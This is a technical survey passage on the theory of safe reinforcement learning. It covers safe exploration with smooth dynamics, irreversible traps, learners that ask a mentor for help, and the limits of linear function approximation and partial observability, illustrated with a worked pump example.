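The results described so far concern finite sets of states. Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so later work assumes smoothness instead of counting states. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that knows its own dynamics but not where the obstacles are. The robot starts in a safe set and takes measurements only in places it can reach safely and return from.

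Their proof shows how smoothness makes exploration finite. The robot measures only at places where the gap between its upper and lower estimates of the constraint is at least $\varepsilon$. The squares of these gaps, added up over $n$ measurements, can't exceed $C\beta_n\gamma_n$, where $C$ depends on the measurement noise, $\beta_n$ sets the width of the error margins and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements can provide about the function. So

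$$n\varepsilon^2\le C\beta_n\gamma_n.$$

For smooth functions, the right-hand side grows more slowly than $n$, so the robot must eventually run out of places worth measuring. Unlike in earlier work, the number of measurements doesn't depend on how finely the space is divided into cells.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) allows the dynamics to be unknown and noisy. The limit applies to the expected total cost of each episode, and the learner starts with at least one policy that meets it. The algorithm first ignores the task and runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain. This narrows the range of plausible models, so the algorithm can certify more policies as safe. It then maximises reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode meets the limit and the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy this process can reach.

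Under the theorem, a new policy counts as safe if it is close enough to a known safe one, and the test of closeness is very strict. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the smoothness constants are 1. If a safe policy's cost stays 1 unit below the limit, a new policy's actions must differ from that policy's by less than about 0.00001 to pass the test. The bound on the number of episodes also grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length. In practice, As and colleagues check more directly whether the new policy would meet the limit under the plausible model that predicts the highest cost. This is still safe as long as the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

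On simulated control tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, the algorithm incurred no costs during ten episodes of exploration. Versions that were not pessimistic about the model incurred costs but ended with higher rewards. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks. A network with random initial weights can't predict what is safe, so they gave every learner 200,000 initial steps in which breaking the limit carried no penalty. The prior knowledge in these tests therefore comes from unprotected learning.

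An episodic learner also needs someone to reset the system after each run. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement. Their learner knows the constraints but not the dynamics, and it learns from one uninterrupted run. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also pass through a state where the learner would gain information.

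If the system follows the predicted path, it reaches the informative state, and if it deviates, the learner finds out that the model was wrong. The learner must always be able to return to the safe set but doesn't have to go back, which saves time. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the learner becomes near-optimal in finite time, with a tolerance that can't be smaller than the noise allows. They report fast and safe learning in car racing and in drone flight with aerodynamic disturbances.

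Their benchmark leaves out safe policies the learner can't reach through a continuous series of other safe policies. Suppose a pump shakes itself apart at medium speeds but runs safely at low and high ones. A learner that relies on smoothness alone, starting slowly and raising the speed in small safe steps, will stop below the dangerous range and never discover that high speeds are safe.

In the newest of these methods, Wendl and colleagues assume that the user already has a single safe but mediocre policy, which might come from recorded data or an imperfect simulator. At each step, the learner adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking its preferred action and following the safe policy afterwards. If the sum is below the limit, it takes its preferred action. Otherwise, it takes the safe policy's action.

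Suppose the learner applies this rule to the pump, with a limit of 4 and always-slow as the safe policy. If the model is exact and the pump heats up after its first fast step, the learner may run the hot pump fast for four steps but must slow down on the fifth. The discounted cost of the hot spell is then 3.69, and one more fast step would raise it to 4.22, above the limit. If the model is uncertain, the learner adds a penalty to the cost estimate and slows down sooner.

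Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the limit with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost over all episodes, whereas the two-phase method of As and colleagues can perform arbitrarily badly while it explores. However, Wendl and colleagues' safe policy must have, from every state, an expected cost no higher than that of the best constrained policy. This assumption is stronger than it first appears, because the safe policy must recover even from situations it would never have entered by itself. They report that their method was safer and earned more reward than existing methods in simulated benchmarks, and that it learned safely on real hardware.

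| Result | Safe starting point | Basis for judging untried actions | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | a home state | a prior belief about the dynamics | finite, random |
| Wachi and Sui | safe states | a smooth safety function | finite, deterministic |
| Roderick and colleagues | a safe set of actions | analogies between actions | finite, random |
| Prajapat and colleagues, 2024 | a safe set of states | a smooth constraint function | continuous, known dynamics |
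| As and colleagues | safe policies | smooth dynamics | continuous, random, with resets |
| Prajapat and colleagues, 2025 | a safe set of states | smooth dynamics | continuous, bounded noise, no resets |
| Wendl and colleagues | one safe policy | smooth dynamics | continuous, random, with resets |

Over these fourteen years, theorists removed the restrictions in the last column one at a time, though no single theorem removes them all. The entries in the two middle columns changed in form, but every method still needs both. The failure probability $\delta$ does not account for the chance that an entry is wrong. If the user sets the smoothness constant too low, the learner can detect the error only by measuring a steeper change than the constant allows, and by then it may already have taken an unsafe step.

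## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

Roderick and colleagues' learner avoids irreversible steps by entering a region only after verifying a way back. Most other theorems assume either that nothing is irreversible or that someone will put the learner back where it started. Without such an assumption or some outside information, no learner can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. In several recent theorems, the learner gets this information from a mentor who answers questions.

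### Where theorems assume recovery

Suppose each time a hot pump runs fast, its casing cracks with probability 0.01, and a cracked pump never earns anything again. The cracked state is a trap, meaning no later behaviour can make up for entering it.

A trap does no harm in Vaswani and colleagues' setting, because the learner can query the generative model about what a cracked pump does next and then go back to querying it about a cool one. In the episodic theorems of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, every episode begins with a working pump, so a crack affects at most the rest of that episode. Bossens and Bishop assume a limited diameter, which rules out traps. Under this assumption a pump can take 1,000 steps to repair, but it can't be beyond repair.

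Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known regret bounds rely on episodes or exclude traps, which are mistakes that cannot be undone. Algorithms with low episodic regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. This is acceptable in a simulator, but Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as cases where a simulation may not capture enough of the physical world to replace real experience.

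Discounting can also hide a trap. With $\gamma=0.9$, always-fast is worth 9.32 despite the risk of cracking, and the cautious policy is worth 6.90, so the "optimal" policy eventually destroys the pump. With $\gamma=0.99$, always-fast is worth 51 and the cautious policy 67. Kosoy therefore defines safe actions by their average value per step as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The cautious policy earns 0.667 per step in the long run. Running a hot pump fast once lowers this to 0.66, so the action is unsafe however large its immediate reward.

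### How a broken pump counts as near-optimal

PAC-MDP theorems, such as the one for R-MAX, cover a single unbroken run in any finite MDP, apparently without requiring that the learner can recover from its mistakes. But they compare the learner with the best behaviour from its current state, not from where it started, so they don't count the lasting loss from a mistake that cannot be undone.

Once the pump cracks, every policy has value zero, so every policy counts as optimal from then on. A learner that cracks the pump on its third step therefore makes at most three mistakes, even though it has lost nearly all of the 67 units that the cautious policy is worth with $\gamma=0.99$. R-MAX is likely to crack the pump because it keeps repeating an action it has not tested enough. If it needs 500 trials of running fast while hot, it has a 99.3% chance of cracking the pump before it completes them.

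Strehl, Li and Littman (2012), in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, believe this definition "captures the essence of measuring learning". It measures how soon a learner acts well in whatever situation it has reached. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates Kakade's version, in which the bound must hold for every starting state. A learner that has just broken its pump must therefore meet the same standard as one that started with a broken pump.

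With a constraint, the benchmark, which is the best permitted policy, may not exist. If a cracked pump also leaks, at a cost of 1 per step, its discounted cost is 100 with $\gamma=0.99$, so no policy that starts from there can meet a limit of 4.

### Two unmarked doors

Comparing the learner with the best policy from the original starting state would set a standard that no algorithm can meet in every environment, as a small example proves.

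A learner stands in front of two unmarked doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room that gives no reward. Neither room has an exit. The good room is on the left in world L and on the right in world R. The learner can also wait outside, which gives no reward.

Until the learner opens a door, it sees exactly the same things in both worlds. Its probability $p$ of ever opening the left door first is therefore the same in both, and so is its probability $q$ of opening the right door first, with $p+q\le1$. It misses the good room with probability $1-p$ in world L and $1-q$ in world R. These add up to

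$$(1-p)+(1-q)=2-(p+q)\ge1,$$

so at least one of them is a half or more.

In that world the learner loses, on average, at least half of the attainable reward. Because it also learns nothing by waiting outside, no number of samples can give a PAC guarantee with $\delta=0.05$. In the previous section's two-button example, a learner forced to act couldn't guarantee safety. Here the learner can stay safe by never opening a door, but then it always misses the good room.

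Each form of recovery solves the problem. One query to a simulator identifies the good door, a reset limits the loss to one episode, and a way out of the bad room limits the loss to a short detour.

### Asking a mentor

Someone who knows the building could also solve the problem with one answer. But over a long run, new situations keep arising, and a learner that asks about all of them never becomes independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when a learner can ask less and less often and still stay safe.

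At each step $t$, their learner sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is its probability of getting through all $T$ steps. A payoff of 0.999 at each of 10,000 steps adds up to 9,990 out of 10,000, which looks excellent, but the product is only 0.00005.

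Regret here is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

For an answer to be useful more than once, it must also apply to similar inputs. The theorems therefore assume "local generalization". If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

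$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In words, copying the mentor's answer from a nearby input adds little risk.

Even so, in general, any algorithm that queries the mentor on a share of steps approaching zero has a worst-case regret approaching 1. The learner can then be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections, each with its own correct action. The risk from a wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer the correct action in the next. With a million steps, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, the learner never queries at least 9,000 of the sections and has to guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000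 each time, so its chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

This construction needs a mentor whose policy can follow any pattern. The positive result restricts which patterns are possible. One sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the possible policies can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "slow down above a certain temperature" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule slows the pump at 60 degrees but not at 80. The inputs must also be reasonably spread out, so that no small range of temperatures is too likely. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the temperature rules fail.

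Under either condition, a learner that knows the set of possible mentor policies can limit the number of mistakes by querying the mentor at random and giving less weight to policies that don't match the answers. It also queries whenever the current input is too far from every earlier query that supports its intended action, which limits the harm from each mistake. If $n$ numbers describe an input, the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of steps with a query as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms and constants.

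### Earning reward in an irreversible world

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still earn very little. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. They define regret as

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

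where $s^m_t$ are the states that the mentor would reach in a separate run from the same start. If the mentor picks the good door and the learner the bad one, the regret includes every later step. This closes the gap in the PAC-MDP definition.

They prove that both the regret and the number of queries grow at most as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

again leaving out logarithms and constants. An example with $n=1$ and $T=10^8$ shows where the exponent comes from:

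1. The learner queries a random 1% of steps, or $10^6$ in total. A standard algorithm that learns from these answers makes only a handful of mistakes on the queried steps. Since they are a random sample, it makes about 100 times as many overall, or roughly 100.
2. The learner also asks whenever no earlier answer recommending its intended action lies within a distance of $10^{-4}$. Covering a range of length 1 takes about 10,000 such queries.
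3. Local generalization now applies to transitions. Copying an answer from within that distance changes the probabilities of the next state by at most $10^{-4}$, if $L=1$. A hundred such mistakes have a combined probability of about 0.01 of leading somewhere the mentor would not have gone.
4. In the worst case, one wrong turn loses all the reward that follows. The expected loss is then at most about $0.01\times10^8=10^6$, or 1% of the largest possible total.

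The bounds deteriorate quickly as states need more numbers to describe them:

| Numbers per state | Growth of regret and queries | Longer run needed to halve both rates | Steps until the learner asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times | $10^8$ |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 64 times | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 4 million times | $10^{44}$ |

Plaut and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They answer a question the 2024 paper left open, whether a learner can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such an environment at all.

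### Doing better than the advisor

Both papers compare the learner with its mentor, so a mediocre mentor sets a low standard. Under Kosoy's earlier theorem, the learner can approach the best possible reward even if its advisor rarely acts optimally. The advisor only has to be "sane", which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$.

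The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor's habits, one of which must be true. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the learner delegates the step to the advisor and updates its beliefs from what the advisor does.

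In the two-door example, the learner would delegate once and see the advisor choose the good room. But always delegating does not work in general. If all actions are safe but differ in reward, an advisor who picks at random is sane, yet earns far less than the best policy.

Let $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon. The regret grows as $h^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $h^{1/4}$. With $h=10^8$, that means about $10^6$ units of lost reward and 100 delegations, before constants. The regret matches the one-dimensional example above, with far fewer delegations. But the constants depend heavily on the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a value of 10 for the theorem's measure of how much reward is lost to recoverable errors, they multiply the regret bound by about 140. The bound then exceeds the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing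 at this horizon.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) object that tracking beliefs about the environment is intractable without strong assumptions, such as a finite list of hypotheses. Kosoy's theorem also requires finitely many states, but a real robot may never see exactly the same state twice.

### What the mentor has to provide

Instead of assuming that the agent can recover from a mistake, both approaches make assumptions about a human mentor. How demanding these assumptions are depends on how competent the mentor is, how much time they have, and how far their answers carry over to new situations.

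The guarantee in Plaut and colleagues (2024) is empty if the mentor is incompetent. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 steps on average survives 100,000 steps with probability 0.00005, so a learner that is certain to fail has a regret of only 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists. Kosoy's condition is stricter, since a surgeon who makes a fatal slip once in 10,000 operations does not count as sane under it.

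Even in the favourable case, the mentor must give a lot of time. In the one-dimensional example, a mentor who needs ten seconds per answer would work for about 117 days without a break. They must also be on call for all $10^8$ steps, because nobody knows when the learner will ask, and each answer has to arrive before the learner acts. Plaut and colleagues (2025) expect that earlier data could reduce the number of queries significantly, but their theorem doesn't include such data.

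Local generalization may be the hardest condition to check. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a description based on size alone makes two very different cases look nearly identical. The learner does not need to know the right description, but it must be able to measure distances in it exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. Some condition of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and the 2024 paper proves that no algorithm can do this in general while asking less and less often.

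*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe option to abstain. On each input, the learner either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there. The learner can therefore follow the policy on inputs close to the familiar one, where the possible loss is limited, and abstain wherever the evidence shows harm. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the learner's average regret per step approaches zero.

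The problem of the two doors returns when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, all inputs lie 1,000 units from the familiar situation, and $L=1$. The policy might earn 1 on every input or lose 999 on every input, and abstaining never reveals which. A learner that always abstains gives up 1,000 units in the good case, while one that tries the policy even once loses at least 999 in the bad case. Whatever the learner does, its expected regret is about 500 or more in one of the two cases. The method also requires that doing nothing be safe, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may harm the patient.

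## What happens when there are too many states to count?

The tabular bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, which is far too large for realistic machines. A robot arm with seven joints gives fourteen readings, a position and a speed for each joint. If an engineer sorts each reading into ten bins, the arm has $10^{14}$ states. With ten actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the relaxed bound is $10^{21}$ samples, which would take 32 million years on a simulator that returns a million per second. Even querying each state-action pair once would take 32 years.

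Camera images produce even more states. An 84 by 84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are about $10^{16992}$ possible images. A learner that treats each image as a separate state will almost never see the same one twice.

When there are too many states to count, a better tabular algorithm can't help, because states in the tabular setting may have nothing in common. To need fewer samples, the learner has to assume that data from one state carry information about others. The smoothness assumption in the safe-exploration theorems is one example.

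### Replacing states with features

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. The formula usually predicts the Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. In the linear case,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)\approx\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(s,a).$$

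The features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ are numbers that describe the situation, such as a joint's distance from its limit, and the learner fits the weights $\theta_i$ to data. In deep learning, a neural network learns the features as well.

Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, prove sample bounds for constrained problems of this kind. They assume a linear CMDP, in which the same $d$ known features describe the transitions, the reward and the cost:

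$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s'),\qquad r(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\psi_{r,i},\qquad c(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\psi_{c,i}.$$

For example, suppose a pump has 1,000 possible temperatures and a dial with 100 settings. An engineer can compute a number $x$ between 0 and 1 from the temperature and the setting. The next temperature follows one fixed distribution with probability $x$ and another with probability $1-x$. The two features $x$ and $1-x$ then describe the transitions for all 100,000 combinations.

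This assumption makes the Q-function of every policy exactly linear. Substituting the formulas for $r$ and $P$ into the definition gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^\pi(s')=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\left[\psi_{r,i}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\mu_i(s')V^\pi(s')\right].$$

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on $s$ or $a$, so $d$ numbers determine the policy's value everywhere, however many states there are.

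The learner can therefore take all its samples at a small "core set" of about $d$ state-action pairs. It chooses them so that errors at these pairs don't grow much elsewhere, just as someone fitting a straight line would measure near both ends. It then runs the primal-dual loop described earlier, but with regression instead of an empirical model. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, 2025) explains that naively estimating the transitions would again take a number of samples proportional to $S$.

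Without a model, solving for the combined reward $r-\lambda c$ gives a good estimate of the combination but not of the cost alone. The loop needs the cost to adjust $\lambda$, so the learner estimates it with a second regression on the same data.

The resulting bounds, up to constants and logarithms, are

$$\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

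One factor of $d$ comes from the number of pairs in the core set, and the other comes from the precision needed at each pair. With 100 features, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, relaxed feasibility takes $10^{12}$ samples, or twelve days on the fast simulator. Strict feasibility with $\zeta=10$ takes $10^{14}$ samples, or about three years. Liu also proves a lower bound for the strict case, valid for small $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$, which has the same form as the upper bound but with a fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two bounds therefore differ by at most one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here.

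Features don't always reduce the bound. In the earlier example with 100 states and 10 actions, the linear relaxed bound is smaller than the tabular one only if three or fewer features describe the whole problem.

### What the features must capture

Liu argues that the linear assumption suits applications where a few features can summarise a complex state, such as a robot's sensor readings. But the features must also describe where every action leads, which takes much more information than summarising the current state.

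This assumption is demanding. In a noiseless machine, each action leads to one definite next state, so each transition distribution puts all its probability on a single point. Distributions concentrated on different points are linearly independent, so combinations of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ can produce at most $d$ of them. A noiseless arm that can move to $10^{14}$ different states therefore needs at least $10^{14}$ features to satisfy the assumption exactly. Noise can make the distributions overlap, but low-dimensional linear transitions remain a special case.

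The cost must also be linear in the features. Suppose a casing is in danger above 80 degrees, so the cost jumps at that temperature. A weighted sum of a constant and the temperature cannot reproduce the jump. The designer can add a feature that switches from 0 to 1 at 80 degrees, but only if they already know where the danger begins.

An algorithm that needs few samples may also need a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues (2025) assume a subroutine that finds the core set, and the one Liu describes searches all state-action pairs for the most informative one. For the robot arm, that means searching $10^{15}$ pairs at each step, unless the features have a structure that allows a shortcut.

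### Nearly linear is not enough

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that roughly accurate features are not enough for efficient learning in the worst case. Even if a linear formula approximates the Q-functions of all policies to within an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, a learner may need a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the horizon $H$.

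For example, a learner might move through a tree by going left or right at each of 30 steps, with a reward of 1 at the end of exactly one of the $2^{30}$ branches. The learner is given the tree's structure but not the location of the reward, so it has to try about half a billion branches on average to find it.

Features do not solve this problem if the predictions made from them can be slightly wrong. A space with $d$ dimensions can contain far more than $d$ directions that are almost at right angles to each other. With about 17,000 dimensions, each of the billion final branches can have its own direction, with any two overlapping by at most 0.1. Setting the weights to the winning branch's direction gives a prediction of 1 for that branch and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other, so the formula is correct to within 0.1. But the directions are the same whichever branch wins, so the learner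 cannot use them to work out where to look.

Du and colleagues prove the same kind of bound when the transitions and rewards are only approximately linear, and also when the best policy is exactly linear with a clear margin between its choices. The bounds hold even if the learner knows every transition, so the difficulty isn't exploration in the usual sense. They also apply to any class of neural networks that includes all linear functions, because that class contains these hard cases.

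The result doesn't rule out efficient learning when errors are well below $\sqrt{H/d}$. Earlier work had shown that efficient learning is possible in fully deterministic systems if the optimal Q-function is exactly linear. Demonstrations of the best policy also remove the difficulty, since the learner can fit that policy by ordinary supervised learning.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, settle what happens if the optimal Q-function is exactly linear but nothing else is assumed. Even with a generative model, any reliable planner needs at least

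$$\min\left(e^{\Omega(d)},\,\Omega(2^H)\right)$$

queries in the worst case, where $\Omega$ hides constants.

In their construction, the same action is best in every state, but it is hidden in a very long list. Its advantage is large at the first step and shrinks by a constant factor at each later one. By the last step, the other actions' rewards are random and so rarely positive that they look like zero. The planner must either go through the list, whose length grows exponentially with $d$, or collect enough data at the last step to detect a tiny difference, which takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with $H$.

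This result rules out a general guarantee based only on a linear optimal Q-function, but it doesn't show that a machine with five actions is hard to control. The construction uses more than 600 million actions when there are 2,600 features, and sample-efficient algorithms exist when the number of actions is a small constant.

### Enough data, but too much computation

A learner can sometimes collect enough data but be unable to process it in a reasonable time. Kane, Lovett and colleagues study problems in which both the optimal Q-function and the optimal value of each state are exactly linear (*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A polynomial number of samples is enough for these problems, but no randomised algorithm can solve them all in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution, which few computer scientists believe.

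The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an MDP. The puzzle has many clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is true, or $x_3$ is false", and the solver must choose true or false for every variable so that all the clauses hold. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and no known method is fast on all such puzzles.

Each state of the MDP is one combination. The environment presents a clause that the current combination breaks, and the learner flips one of its three variables. If the puzzle has a solution, at least one of these flips brings the combination closer to it. Reaching the solution earns a large reward, while running out of time gives a reward too rarely to provide the learner with useful hints. A good policy has to reach the solution, so an algorithm that quickly learned such a policy would also solve the puzzle quickly.

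The result holds with two actions and deterministic transitions, but only if the rewards are random. If the rewards are deterministic too, an algorithm can solve the problem in time proportional to $dH$. Kane and colleagues (2022) also suggest that a clear gap between the values of the best and second-best actions could make efficient computation possible.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the bound. If 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, these learning problems take time that grows roughly as $e^{\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/4})}$. The result concerns very large problems, since with $d = 10{,}000$ features and $H = 10{,}000$ steps the expression is only about 22,000.

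| Linear in known features | What the theorem rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| All Q-functions, with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ (Du and colleagues) | polynomially many samples in general, even with known transitions | learning with much smaller errors |
| The optimal policy, exactly (Du and colleagues) | the same | learning from demonstrations |
| The optimal Q-function, exactly (Weisz and colleagues) | polynomially many queries in general, even with a simulator | efficient sampling with few actions, or in fully deterministic systems |
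| The optimal Q-function and state values, exactly (Kane and colleagues (2022)) | a polynomial-time algorithm, unless NP = RP | learning from polynomially many samples; fast computation if rewards are deterministic |

All four results also apply to constrained problems, which include ordinary MDPs as a special case.

### When the sensors miss part of the state

So far the learner could see the state, even when there were too many states to count. If its sensors miss something important, its observations don't satisfy the Markov assumption. This problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

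Suppose the two-state pump has no thermometer. After a slow step it is cool. It is then hot with probability 0.5 after one fast step, 0.75 after two, and 0.875 after three. The observation is the same each time, but the risk depends on the operator's earlier actions. A learner that treats "no reading" as a single state would estimate one average risk for all these situations.

Ignoring the past also reduces the reward. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a cost limit of 4, the best policy without memory or a clock runs the pump fast with probability 0.635 at every step and earns 6.35. Repeating the cycle fast, fast, slow earns 7.01 at a cost of 3.90. The best policy with a thermometer earns 7.44.

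In principle, the learner can restore the Markov property by tracking its belief, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen and done. For the pump, counting the fast steps since the last slow one is enough, but in general the belief can depend on the entire history. With ten possible readings and two actions, there are about $10^{13}$ possible histories after ten steps.

Hidden states can make learning exponentially slow even if there are few of them. For example, suppose a lock opens after a secret sequence of 30 left and right presses. Its state is just the number of presses so far and whether any of them was wrong. If a lamp goes out at the first wrong press, each failed attempt reveals one more press of the sequence, and the learner opens the lock within 31 attempts. Without the lamp, the learner may need about a billion attempts.

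When part of the state is hidden, planning is hard even if the learner knows every transition probability. For example, suppose the environment secretly picks one clause of a 3-SAT puzzle at random, and the learner sets the variables one by one and earns 1 if that clause holds. A learner that could see the clause would only need to satisfy that one, but a learner that can't see it is certain to earn 1 only if it satisfies every clause, which means solving the puzzle. Even coming within a tenth of the best expected reward is NP-hard in general. When partial observations arrive along the way, finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP.

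Some structured cases are easier to learn. In a block MDP, each observation can come from only one hidden state. There might be $10^{16992}$ possible photographs of the pump's temperature gauge, but each one shows either a cool pump or a hot one, so the learner only has to discover the two groups. In a reactive POMDP, the latest observation is enough to determine the value of each action. Kane and colleagues (2022) list both among the classes that permit sample-efficient learning, but note that most of these classes still lack computationally efficient algorithms.

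In an "observable" POMDP, different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations, so old information soon stops mattering and a short recent history is enough. Kane and colleagues (2023) cite algorithms that learn in such environments in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. One example is $n^{\log_2 n}$, which is about $10^{30}$ for $n=1{,}000$.

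### Why deep learning often succeeds anyway

Deep reinforcement learning regularly solves problems whose worst-case bounds are too large to be useful, often with random exploration, which takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property that separates the easy environments from the hard ones.

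The BRIDGE dataset contains 155 deterministic environments from popular benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. Their horizons range from 10 to 200 steps. For each environment, a program listed every state and transition, in some cases tens of millions of states, so the researchers who built it could calculate theoretical bounds exactly and compare them with what real algorithms need.

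In about two-thirds of the environments, a learner could act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular deep learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property. It did so in 15 of the other 51.

A simple game shows why random play can be informative. In each of 50 steps, the player chooses between two actions, one of which earns a point. If the first move is correct and the rest are random, the total score averages 25.5 points. If the first move is wrong, it averages 24.5. Scores vary by about 3.5 points from game to game, so 400 random games for each move are enough to identify the better one reliably. Repeating this at every step takes 40,000 games, although there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of moves. The method works even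 if the player learns the score only at the end of each game.

But if the game awards one point for a perfect sequence and nothing otherwise, a player who makes the correct first move and then plays at random wins about once in 560 trillion games. In that case, the player has to search nearly all the sequences.

The effective horizon measures where an environment lies between these extremes. Its definition uses an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy):

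1. From the current step, GORP tries every sequence of $k$ actions.
2. It follows each sequence with random play, repeats this $m$ times and averages the total rewards.
3. It adopts the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

With $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode, this takes $T^2A^km$ steps in total. Writing $m$ as a power of $A$ turns the total into

$$T^2A^H,\qquad\text{where}\qquad H=k+\log_A m.$$

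The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million steps, compared with $10^{25}$ in the worst case. PPO and another standard algorithm, deep Q-network (DQN), each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

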